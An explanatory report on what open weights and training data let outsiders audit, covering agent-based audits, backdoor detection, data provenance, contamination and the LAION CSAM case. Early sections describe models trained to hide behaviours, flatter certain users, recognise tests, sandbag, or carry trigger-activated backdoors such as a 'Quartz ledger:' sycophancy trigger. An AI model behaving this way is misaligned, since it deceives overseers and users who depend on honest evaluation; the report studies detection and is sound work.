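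The second of these exposed a model that gave researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated people from different companies. No tool that read the model's internal activity found this behaviour.

Tools that used internal activity were less helpful overall. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone, partly because it followed false leads from unclear results.

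Public weights help even with methods that only send text and read the answer. Someone who runs the weights can always write the start of a reply or switch off the chat format, while the company behind a hosted service can prevent users from doing either. The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model that often used its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs where it could have used plain text completion without a helper, it never tried. A human specialist or a more capable agent might get more from the internal tools.

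The agent's success also depended on how the target model was trained. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Outsiders rarely know which kind they have, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues add that even their harder models may be too easy. They trained in each behaviour separately, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops during ordinary training.

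### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could conceal a behaviour without anyone training it to. Taylor and colleagues cite research showing that leading models can have some awareness that they are being evaluated, and can behave differently when they are. Models can also lower their performance to imitate a weaker system, and some have schemed to reach a goal in scenarios that researchers designed for the purpose. Sandbagging requires these abilities, but having them does not show that a model uses them to deceive its examiners. Taylor and colleagues think basic monitoring would probably catch today's models if they tried to sandbag.

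If a model recognises every question as a test, repeating the test a thousand times gives a very precise measurement of how it behaves in tests, but not of how it behaves in ordinary use. Adding examiners does not help if the model recognises all their questions too.

An examiner who has the weights can try to change what kind of situation the model treats itself as being in. Hua and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, built a model that recognises evaluations and studied how to steer it into acting as it would in ordinary use. It's unclear how well this works on a model that learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because the examiner has no known answer to check the result against. The examiner can also fine-tune the model on examples, but this suits tests of ability better than tests of conduct. Training a model on a correct answer can show that it was able to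 solve a problem, but training it on an honest answer might simply make it more honest.

### Comparing a model with its ancestor

Many published models are fine-tuned versions of an earlier one. If the earlier model is also public, an examiner can subtract its weights from the newer model's to see exactly how fine-tuning changed them. Comparing weights can also help test whether one model was derived from another. Two models trained from different random starting weights should not end up with closely matching weights, so a close match is evidence of a shared origin in disputes over copied models.

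The difference between two models' weights is still a very long list of numbers. Researchers have tried to interpret it mainly to find backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the tester would have to guess the trigger.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If fine-tuning trained a model to respond to a certain token, the parts of the model that process it should have changed unusually strongly for that token. The method measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token and ranks all the tokens by the result.

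Simply ranking tokens this way fails because most of what is measured is unrelated to any trigger. When Khilar ranked the tokens for two unrelated fine-tuned models with no backdoor, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The solution was to fine-tune several clean copies of the same ancestor, calculate the normal score for each token, and look for tokens that scored far above it.

One test model agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested, but only if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". A method for finding such triggers from a model's weights picked out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It ranked an exact piece of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two families of small models. Khilar had committed to the procedure in writing before creating those triggers, which makes the result more convincing. The method fails against an attacker who prepares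 for it.

The models had well under a billion weights, and the method may not work on larger ones. Khilar cites TrojAI, a research programme on such attacks, which concluded that weight analysis works best on small models and much worse on large, complex ones. Finding the trigger also doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method uses to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A user could block the trigger phrase, but would not know which weights to correct.

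In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to summarize how fine-tuning changed a model's weights in a one-page list of the most affected tokens. A language model then read the list and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The backdoors made a small coding model write programs that sent requests to the wrong web address. The language model flagged 40 of 47 models with this backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description said that the new address was intended, it flagged only one of the 47. Comparing weights can reveal a change, but an examiner needs honest documentation to know whether the change is a flaw.

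Even a 2.2% rate of false alarms would matter in large-scale screening. Suppose one in every 1,000 fine-tuned models on a public website had such a backdoor. At these rates, a search of 10,000 models would flag eight or nine of the ten bad ones and nearly 220 clean ones, so someone would have to examine about 25 clean models for each real backdoor found.

Bulut did not find reading the weights better than running the model. The same reader flagged 46 of the 47 when it saw how the two models' outputs compared on six sample tasks, a test that takes little compute. For adapters, which are small sets of added weights that people often train in place of the whole model, the reader flagged none of 48 backdoors from the weights and 41 from the outputs.

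### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better tools would not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly keep a way to get any application approved by changing a few details.

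The first theorem concerns examiners who can only send inputs and read outputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which nobody can forge without a secret key. Under that assumption, a dishonest trainer can put a backdoor in any such model, and no efficient method will let these examiners find even one input on which it differs from the clean version. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

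In the second theorem, which covers only certain simple networks, the examiner also has the weights and the training data. For one type of network, the theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution. For another, it assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network, a problem known as planted clique. Under these assumptions, no efficient examiner can tell a model with the backdoor from a clean one. Publishing the weights and training data of such a model would therefore not be enough to show that it is safe.

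In November 2026 Anthropic shared AI-found results about lattices that bear on assumptions of this kind, including a new attack for future quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack exploits extra algebraic structure that some lattices have. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, and other results strengthened the case that these lattices are secure. The theorem relies on lattice problems in general, without the extra structure, so the new attack does not appear to affect it.

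In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new running time for *n* variables as roughly 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √log *n*, where the hypothesis required 2 to the power of a constant times *n*. The new running time is shorter but still grows far faster than any fixed power of *n*. The backdoor theorems need only the weaker assumption that no efficient solution exists, so the refutation does not affect them.

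A proof that P equals NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which would make secure signatures impossible. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

Unpublished results also create some uncertainty. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They gave no details, but said the weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Those standards include a signature scheme, and the first theorem requires only that one secure scheme exists, so the assumptions appear to hold for now. If one of them failed, the theorem that depends on it would no longer apply, but examiners would not automatically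 gain a practical way to find backdoors.

A newer result depends less on such assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors in a large class of deep networks while keeping the weights statistically almost the same as those of an honestly trained model. Even unlimited computing power would not help an examiner tell the two apart. Cryptography is needed only to stop other people from using the backdoor.

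These results are about a trainer who controls the whole process. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only slip bad examples into the training data is in a weaker position. If the attacker can influence training only through the examples' labels, the model has to learn the rule for the trigger from those examples, and an examiner can learn it the same way. The proof assumes that the examiner has the weights, knows the training procedure, and has as many labelled examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor as the attacker used. Publishing the training code helps with the second condition. The third is harder to meet because examples of the trigger usually come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating a past attack.

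## What does open training data let outsiders check?

An examiner who has only a model's weights can show that the model gives the wrong date for a treaty, but not which text the date came from. The examiner also can't establish whether the developer trained the model on the questions in a test, or whose writing it learned from. A model tends to predict text from its training data more confidently than similar text that is new to it, so unusual confidence is a clue that the model was trained on a text. But a famous speech is easy to predict anyway, and a model trained on a reworded test question may show no special confidence in the original.

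Outsiders who have the training data can look at it directly, but it contains trillions of words, and reading all of them for every question would take far too long.

### How to search a trillion words

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that can count, in a fraction of a second, how often any phrase appears in a collection of training text. It relies on a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow.

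Take a text of seven words: "the drug helps but the drug harms". Starting from each word in turn and reading to the end gives seven pieces of text, called suffixes. In alphabetical order they are:

| Row | Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | but the drug harms |
| 2 | 6 | drug harms |
| 3 | 2 | drug helps but the drug harms |
| 4 | 7 | harms |
| 5 | 3 | helps but the drug harms |
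| 6 | 5 | the drug harms |
| 7 | 1 | the drug helps but the drug harms |

The suffix array is the middle column: 4, 6, 2, 7, 3, 5, 1. The index stores only these numbers and one copy of the text, because each number is the position in the text where reading starts.

To count "the drug", the engine first checks the middle row, "harms". The phrase comes after "harms" in the alphabet, so the engine can rule out rows 1 to 4. It then checks row 6, the middle of the remaining rows, and finds a match. Suffixes that start with the same words are always next to each other, so the engine only needs to find the first and last matching rows, here 6 and 7. The phrase therefore occurs twice, starting at words 5 and 1.

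Each comparison rules out half of the remaining rows, so even a text of 1.4 trillion tokens needs only about 41 comparisons to find one end of the matching block. Liu and colleagues indexed a public dataset of that size, RedPajama, in about two days on one machine with 128 processors. The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for the position, or about 10 terabytes in all. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. (The real index sorts tokens by their code numbers instead of alphabetically, but the search works the same way.)

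### Linking an answer to training text

Examiners often start with a model's output and want to know where it came from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this, built on the same index. For one of Ai2's Olmo 2 models, it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data.

Suppose the seven words above were the whole training set, and the model wrote "the drug heals". That phrase isn't in the text, but alphabetically it falls between row 6, "the drug harms", and row 7, "the drug helps". The longest match must be with one of those two neighbours, so a single search shows that the match ends after "the drug". OLMoTrace runs this search from every word of the answer at once and drops any match that is part of a longer one.

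Most matches are uninteresting, since nearly every answer contains common phrases like "at the end of the". OLMoTrace therefore multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long and to contain rare words. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match, merges overlapping matches, and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

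In one example, an Olmo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and a user could open the original web page and judge whether to trust it. In another, a phrase in a story written in the style of Tolkien matched a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

The tool is much weaker when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on copied code with renamed variables. On passages of more than 15 tokens, it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first, because every new name interrupts the match. Developers also rewrite text on purpose. Ai2 drew 5.9% of the tokens for one later stage of Olmo 3's training from "Reddit To Flashcards", a synthetic set of questions and answers. A Reddit user who searched that set for their own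 sentences might find nothing, even if the model had learned from what they wrote.

### How old a model's knowledge is

Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date when they stopped collecting training data. Someone asking for tax advice may assume the model knows the rules as of that date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on eight models, including Olmo. They took the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles, collected a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted each version. They defined a model's effective cutoff as the month whose versions it predicted best.

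Three older models had trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and they were best at predicting articles as they stood that month. A model trained on RedPajama was best at predicting articles as they stood in mid-2019, even though its data included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023. Olmo's effective cutoff, the date whose articles it predicted best, was later than mid-2019, but old text had pulled it back too.

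Cheng and colleagues could measure all of this without the training data, but they needed the data to find an explanation that developers could act on. They searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of public training text for copies of the articles and matched each copy to the month whose version it most resembled. In RedPajama, over 80% of the copies dated from before 2023. New crawls of the web pick up many old copies of Wikipedia from other sites, and the filters meant to remove duplicates missed some that differed only in their spacing.

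For most models, outsiders can measure how outdated the model's knowledge is but can't check why. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b ends in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff OpenAI lists. Outsiders can't check whether old copies in the training data are the cause, because OpenAI has not published the data. *ViAdminShift* (2026) found that models still give outdated answers when it tested them on the administrative map Vietnam adopted in 2025. One set of questions covered places that the reform had absorbed into others. When the prompt contained no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer to these questions at least 89% of the time. The paper suggests that older text may be more plentiful in the training data, but it did not measure that data.

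### Bias in clinical uses

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked an Olmo model to write 1,000 short patient descriptions for each disease they studied. In the descriptions, 98% of patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, were female, compared with about 64% of real patients in the United States. Among patients with hepatitis B, 74% were Asian, compared with about 21% of real patients.

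The researchers then looked for where the model represents a patient's sex. They recorded a layer's internal values while the model processed the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied them into the same layer while it wrote about a patient with sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis. When they at least doubled the strength of the copied values, the model described every patient as male. In the example they give, the rest of the description hardly changed.

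The researchers used the same technique to test whether a patient's sex affected the model's decisions. They took the hospital records of 1,000 women with anxiety, removed all words that revealed the patient's sex, and then set the sex by changing the model's internal values. When asked whether the patient was at risk of depression, the model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often when the sex was set to female than when it was set to male. In a similar test of race, it answered yes 8.3 points more often for Black patients than for white ones, though this gap varied a lot with the wording of the question. The difference between the sexes is not necessarily an error, because doctors diagnose depression more often in women. It is harder to justify a model treating a disease that mostly affects women as one that men hardly ever get.

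This study's experiments used only the model's weights and internal activity, so any open-weight model would have worked, although Ai2 lists the study among those for which a fully open model was essential. The experiments show where the model represents sex, but not where in the training data it learned to link sex with a disease.

Outsiders can look for the source of a model's bias by comparing the model with its training text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined an older model trained on hospital notes. It tested how the patient's race and gender changed the model's word predictions in 98 sentences from real notes. Of the statistically significant effects, 65.6% went against the pattern in the notes. For example, the notes might use a word more often about white patients while the model gave it a higher probability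 for Black patients. ClinicalBERT was built from an earlier model trained on other text, and the bias could have come from there. The audit's conclusion that the model itself produces most of the bias is therefore premature.

### Reworded test questions

This reference opened with a paper on test questions, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched Olmo 3's training data for examples that set the same task as a test question in different words. An exact search can't find these, so they used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. They compared the test questions with all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the data from the earlier stages, 260 gigabytes in total. A language model then judged whether the closest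 matches were duplicates. The researchers checked 190 of its judgements by hand and found that it rarely accepted a false match but missed a fair number of real ones.

Every question in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one reworded duplicate in the data. So did 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a harder test based on programming contests. Such duplicates can appear without anyone cheating. For example, one MBPP question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several such functions.

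Ai2 had filtered its data to remove test questions, but when the researchers reproduced its method, it caught only 5.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. Other developers' methods did little better or worse. The researchers also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 reports Olmo 3's score. Ai2 has since corrected that error.

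### From a match to a cause

Finding duplicates does not prove that they raised Olmo 3's scores, because the model might have solved the same problems without them. Liu and colleagues similarly warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as the cause of an answer, or as evidence that it is right. A common claim may appear in thousands of documents, but the tool shows ten. The model may also have worked out the answer from other material.

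*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) studied models that give outdated medical answers. It found that Olmo's training data contained all the medical reviews used in the paper's test, and that the older reviews were more common in that data. This could explain why models repeat old advice, but the paper offers the explanation only as a hypothesis.

A model may also make a false claim that appears nowhere in its training data. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drug names by adding real endings to made-up beginnings. When asked about "dimicillin", models described it as an antibiotic, as they would a real drug whose name ends in "-cillin". Searching the training data for "dimicillin" should find nothing, even though the mistake comes from a pattern in the names of real drugs.

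To show that certain passages cause a behaviour, someone has to train one model with them and another without them, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. Training involves chance, so it is best to repeat both runs several times and compare the averages.

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment. They chose MuSR, a test of reasoning about written stories, because they had found no duplicates of it in Olmo 3's data. They trained an early version of Olmo 3 on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second run, they replaced 500 of those with reworded versions of 125 MuSR questions, four for each. After ten passes through the data, the second model scored 16.9 points higher than the first on those 125 questions, and 11.4 points higher on another 125 that neither model had trained on in any form. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models showed similar gains of 9.9 and 11.4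 points on the second group.

In a separate experiment, training on examples that resembled MuSR questions but were not duplicates made almost no difference, so similar subject matter doesn't explain the gain. Scores on another test of detective stories also stayed mostly flat, which suggests the models got better at MuSR without getting better at reasoning. That result is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 did little better than chance on the other test to begin with.

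The experiment shows that reworded questions can inflate a score, including on questions that nobody copied, but not how much they inflated Olmo 3's published scores. Part of the 11.4 points came from the ordinary model's score falling from 57.4% to 51.0% during training. The researchers also based the number of duplicates on what they had found for MBPP, and most tests probably have fewer, since MBPP consists of everyday programming tasks.

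Someone could settle the matter by retraining Olmo 3 without the duplicates, which Ai2's published code and checkpoints make possible in principle. But removing all the duplicates would be hard. The standard filters the researchers tried caught only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates, even when used together. Removing a few would prove little, because if a model can learn the same thing from any of ten passages, taking out one changes nothing. Mathematical methods can estimate a passage's influence without retraining, but Liu and colleagues think they require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

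Sometimes a developer has already trained the models needed to test the effect of duplicates. The Pythia models come in two versions, one trained on the full Pile and one on a copy with duplicates removed. Cheng and colleagues compared them and found that the effective cutoff was earlier without the extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia. This comparison is much better evidence about the effect of duplicates than a count of them.

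### Why few developers publish their data

*How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 159,000 models on Hugging Face and found that 14% disclosed their training datasets. That figure is at least three years old, because the survey's files, *Dataset of the paper* (2023), went online in October 2023. In the newest comparable count, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 7.1% of 1.9 million models named a training dataset in their metadata, the labels that a website can read automatically.

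The two figures don't prove that developers have become more secretive, because the newer count misses datasets that developers mentioned only in ordinary text. The number of models with a named dataset also rose, from about 22,000 to 137,000. Most models on the site get little attention, and fewer than 8% have even one "like".

Downloads are a better guide to what people use. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models that disclose their training data received over 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Even the 39% figure overstates disclosure, because the study considered only the fine-tuning data for fine-tuned models. Such a model could count as disclosed even if nobody outside the company that built the original model knew what that model was trained on.

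Researchers who can't get a model's training data have to study a substitute. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) investigated why models are more accurate about what a drug treats than about who must not take it. Their main models were from the Qwen family, whose training data is not public, so they examined Wikipedia and abstracts of medical papers instead. These sources named 29% of the conditions that a drug treats but only 16% of those that make it dangerous. The models used both kinds of fact equally well when a passage stated them, so the gap in the text is a plausible cause. But without the training data, researchers can't tell how many of the missing warnings it contained from other sources.

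Copyright gives developers a strong reason to keep their training data secret. In 2020, a programmer took nearly 200,000 books, many of them under copyright, from a pirate library. The collection, called Books3, became part of the Pile, and in February 2023 Meta named Books3 as a source in the paper on its first Llama model. That July, three writers, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta and cited the paper in their complaint. The Llama 2 paper, published the same month, said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Meta must have written most of it before the suit, but any company could see the advantage of disclosing less.

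Publication also made it easy for other authors to check whether they had a claim. In September 2023 The Atlantic put a search tool online that let authors look for their own books in Books3. The previous month, a Danish anti-piracy group had got the main site hosting Books3 to take it down. The takedown protected authors' rights, but it also stopped researchers from downloading the files and studying what models had learned from them.

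Secrecy protects a developer only partly, because a court can order it to hand over evidence. Evidence in the authors' case showed that Meta had also downloaded books from another pirate library, LibGen. A judge nevertheless ruled in June 2025 that Meta's training on their books was fair use, mainly because the authors had not shown that it harmed the market for their work. Even a developer that expects to win in court may prefer not to show every publisher what it copied.

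Cheng and colleagues say that many developers also withhold their data to protect a competitive advantage, since the choice and mixture of text affect how good a model is. A company that has licensed a newspaper's archive may have no right to republish it. Liu and colleagues point out that a search tool makes personal information and offensive text easier to find, along with copyrighted material. In an extreme case, illegal images were discovered through the public dataset LAION-5B.

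Publishing training data can also embarrass a developer. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the flaws in Olmo 3's data only because Ai2 had published it, and they warn that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is worse than other models. If readers do conclude that, developers will learn to protect their reputations by hiding their data.

A developer could let outsiders search its training data without giving them a copy. OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has the full training data, and an author could use a similar service to look for their own sentences. But outsiders would have to trust that the index was complete, and they could run only the searches the company allowed. An exact search would also have missed the reworded test questions in Olmo 3's data, which the researchers found because they could process the text with their own method.

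## Why did illegal images stay in public datasets for years?

Two public image datasets led their users to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), one for more than a year and the other for six years. CSAM is illegal in most countries, and no honest researcher wants it in a dataset. If open data lets outsiders catch serious flaws quickly, they should have caught this one sooner.

The larger dataset, LAION-5B, came from the German nonprofit LAION. It listed 5.8 billion links to images on the web, and developers used parts of it to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The smaller, NudeNet, held more than 700,000 pictures for training software to detect nudity.

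### Early warnings about LAION

LAION takes its links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each entry gives an image's address, its caption, and automatic estimates, such as whether the image is suitable to view at work. The images stay on the web until someone downloads them to train a model. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, wanted the data to be public so that a handful of powerful companies would not control AI (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children*).

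In 2021 LAION released an earlier dataset, LAION-400M, with about 414 million entries. People using its search page soon complained that harmless searches returned pornography. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe confirmed this and tested LAION's automatic labels in *Multimodal datasets* (2021). Among the entries that matched one ordinary search word, 11,782 had a sexual term in the caption or web address. LAION's software had rated 9,327 of these as probably suitable. The test was crude, because its list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", but it gave LAION good reason to distrust its filters. *Multimodal datasets* warned about pornography, racist material and slurs, but not specifically about child abuse.

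LAION also knew of the more serious risk that its data might include links to illegal material. When a researcher asked on its public chat server in 2021 how it dealt with such links, its lead engineer replied that the team had tried to remove them but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). LAION went on to publish LAION-5B, which was 14 times as large as LAION-400M. Google's developers were more cautious with Imagen, an image generator they had trained partly on LAION-400M. They decided not to release it in 2022, after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data.

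In August 2022, someone reported one of LAION-5B's 5.8 billion entries to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, because the caption seemed to refer to child abuse. Seven months later, one of LAION's engineers replied that the link was dead but that he had removed the entry anyway because of the caption.

Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, found another suspicious caption and raised it publicly. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist responded that people had spent a lot of time and energy looking for illegal images and had found none. That may well have been true, but it was weak evidence that the dataset was clean, because they had no suitable way to search.

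### Searching without looking

Champandard took his concern to David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. In the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel said an outside party had approached his team after failing to get anyone to act. He started work around September 2023. The first sample he checked contained no known illegal images, but it led him to develop a better search method.

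He relied on hash matching. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file to identify it. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of images they have confirmed to be illegal. A researcher can calculate the hash of an unknown image and check it against these lists without anyone having to look at the picture.

Hashes come in two kinds. A *cryptographic hash* identifies an exact copy. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so it almost never flags the wrong picture but misses any copy that someone has resized or saved again. A *perceptual hash* describes roughly what the picture looks like. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average. Two copies of a photograph will differ in only a few squares, and the program reports a match if the number of differences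 is below a chosen limit. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

Compiling the lists takes a lot of human work. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, says that its analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. But a list can reveal only images that somebody has already found and confirmed.

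*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined both kinds of hash with two other methods. Thiel selected the entries most likely to be illegal and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that calculates perceptual hashes and compares them with those of known images. Microsoft's system fetched each picture, so his team never downloaded or viewed it. He passed the addresses of matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff may legally examine such images. He then used the confirmed matches to choose more entries to scan. He also searched for material not yet on any list, using software that estimates whether an image is illegal.

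The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them.

Both numbers are probably too low. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, but the images may still have been online when developers trained their models. The hash lists were also incomplete. His "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he found.

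### The odds of finding one by chance

With 1,008 confirmed items in 5.8 billion entries, the chance *p* that a randomly chosen entry is one of them is about one in 5.8 million. Someone who views *n* random images will see at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*, or roughly 17 million images. A person who looked at one image every second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to view that many.

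Even if there were five times as many, which is Thiel's highest guess, the viewer would need to look at 3.4 million images. So thousands of people could each have looked at a few hundred pictures in LAION-5B and honestly reported seeing nothing illegal.

Outsiders could not easily check every entry by machine either. Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepted about five addresses a second by default. At that speed, scanning the whole dataset would take 37 years, and even 32 million entries would take 74 days, so he had to choose carefully what to scan and find ways to speed up the work. The targeting worked, producing about one confirmed item for every 32,000 entries examined.

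### Who may lawfully look

Most flaws in a dataset become easier to confirm when more people examine them, but the law prevents this for illegal images. 404 Media reports that most US institutions, including Thiel's, are not allowed to view CSAM, even to verify a finding. Anyone who clicked a link in LAION-5B to check a suspicious caption risked committing a crime.

A few organisations have special arrangements to handle these images. Canadian law makes some exceptions for research, so some American researchers send material to the Canadian Centre for verification. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and removes such images, has an agreement with prosecutors that lets it download and keep them for its work. Two researchers at Purdue University in Indiana have law-enforcement status and do this work in a secure police facility.

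These restrictions protect the children in the images, who are harmed again by each additional viewer. But they also prevent almost everyone from repeating a study like Thiel's in full. LAION pointed out in 2024 that no third party had checked his figure of 1,008 since he published it. That is a fair criticism of most research, but it is hard to act on when so few people may lawfully check the figure.

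The law also gives dataset makers little reason to search. US online services must report apparent CSAM when they become aware of it, but they don't have to look for it. Bryce Westlake, a forensic researcher, told 404 Media that dataset makers probably ignore the problem because they have no solution. In his view, the public would accept only a dataset with no illegal images, which is impossible, so the makers prefer not to know whether theirs contains any.

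A bill, the U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), would change that incentive for some people. It would have a federal agency write a voluntary procedure for finding, removing and reporting such images in data collected automatically from the web. Developers and professional data collectors who followed the procedure would be protected from most lawsuits over that work. The bill doesn't mention independent researchers who examine someone else's dataset, so a person in Thiel's position might not be protected. Senators introduced it in July 2025, and LegiList's tracking page, *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), shows no action after its referral to a committee.

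### Withdrawal and the dispute over notice

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. It later complained that it had learned of the findings only that day, and from Bloomberg rather than Stanford. LAION (2024) argued that Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months and should have told LAION first, as security researchers normally do, so that it could act before the public found out. Gizmodo reported that LAION took the data offline after receiving an advance copy of the report, which fits LAION's account because journalists had copies before publication.

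The best evidence for LAION's complaint is that it withdrew the dataset within a day of finding out in December. If told in October, it could probably have acted as quickly, and fewer people would have downloaded the links. Early notice would also have reduced the risk that news coverage would send people looking for the material while the dataset was still available.

Stanford had some reasons not to rely on LAION. An outsider who reported the problem in August 2022 had waited seven months for an answer and failed to get action. The team also reported the addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre, which could get the images themselves taken off the web. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to stop the distribution of a dataset with no central host. But a slow response to one stranger's message doesn't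 show that LAION would have ignored 1,008 confirmed cases from Stanford. LAION has the better argument on whether Stanford should have notified it, but that doesn't explain why LAION hadn't run such a check itself before publishing the dataset.

### The cleaned version

LAION planned to put its datasets back online in January 2024 but didn't do so until 30 August. One difficulty was that removing the illegal links could expose them, because many people had kept copies of the original and could compare them with a cleaned version to see which entries were missing. Thiel started the project hoping to clean the dataset but came to think that websites should stop offering it altogether. LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries so that a comparison would not single out the illegal ones.

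LAION looked for the illegal links by comparing the hashes of its images with lists from the IWF and the Canadian Centre, which together held 16.2 million hashes, and with a much shorter list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links. The new version, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion entries, and downloaders must state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

In early 2023, LAION calculated hashes of its images so that it could detect whether someone had replaced an image after LAION listed it. For most of the year before the Stanford report, it therefore had the image hashes it needed to find known illegal images, but not the lists of known illegal hashes to compare them with.

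LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands. Many of the links were probably dead, so the number that still led to illegal images may have been much lower. But LAION's own log gives reason to doubt that the matching caught everything:

| Source of the list | Hashes on the list | Matching links in LAION-5B |
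|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

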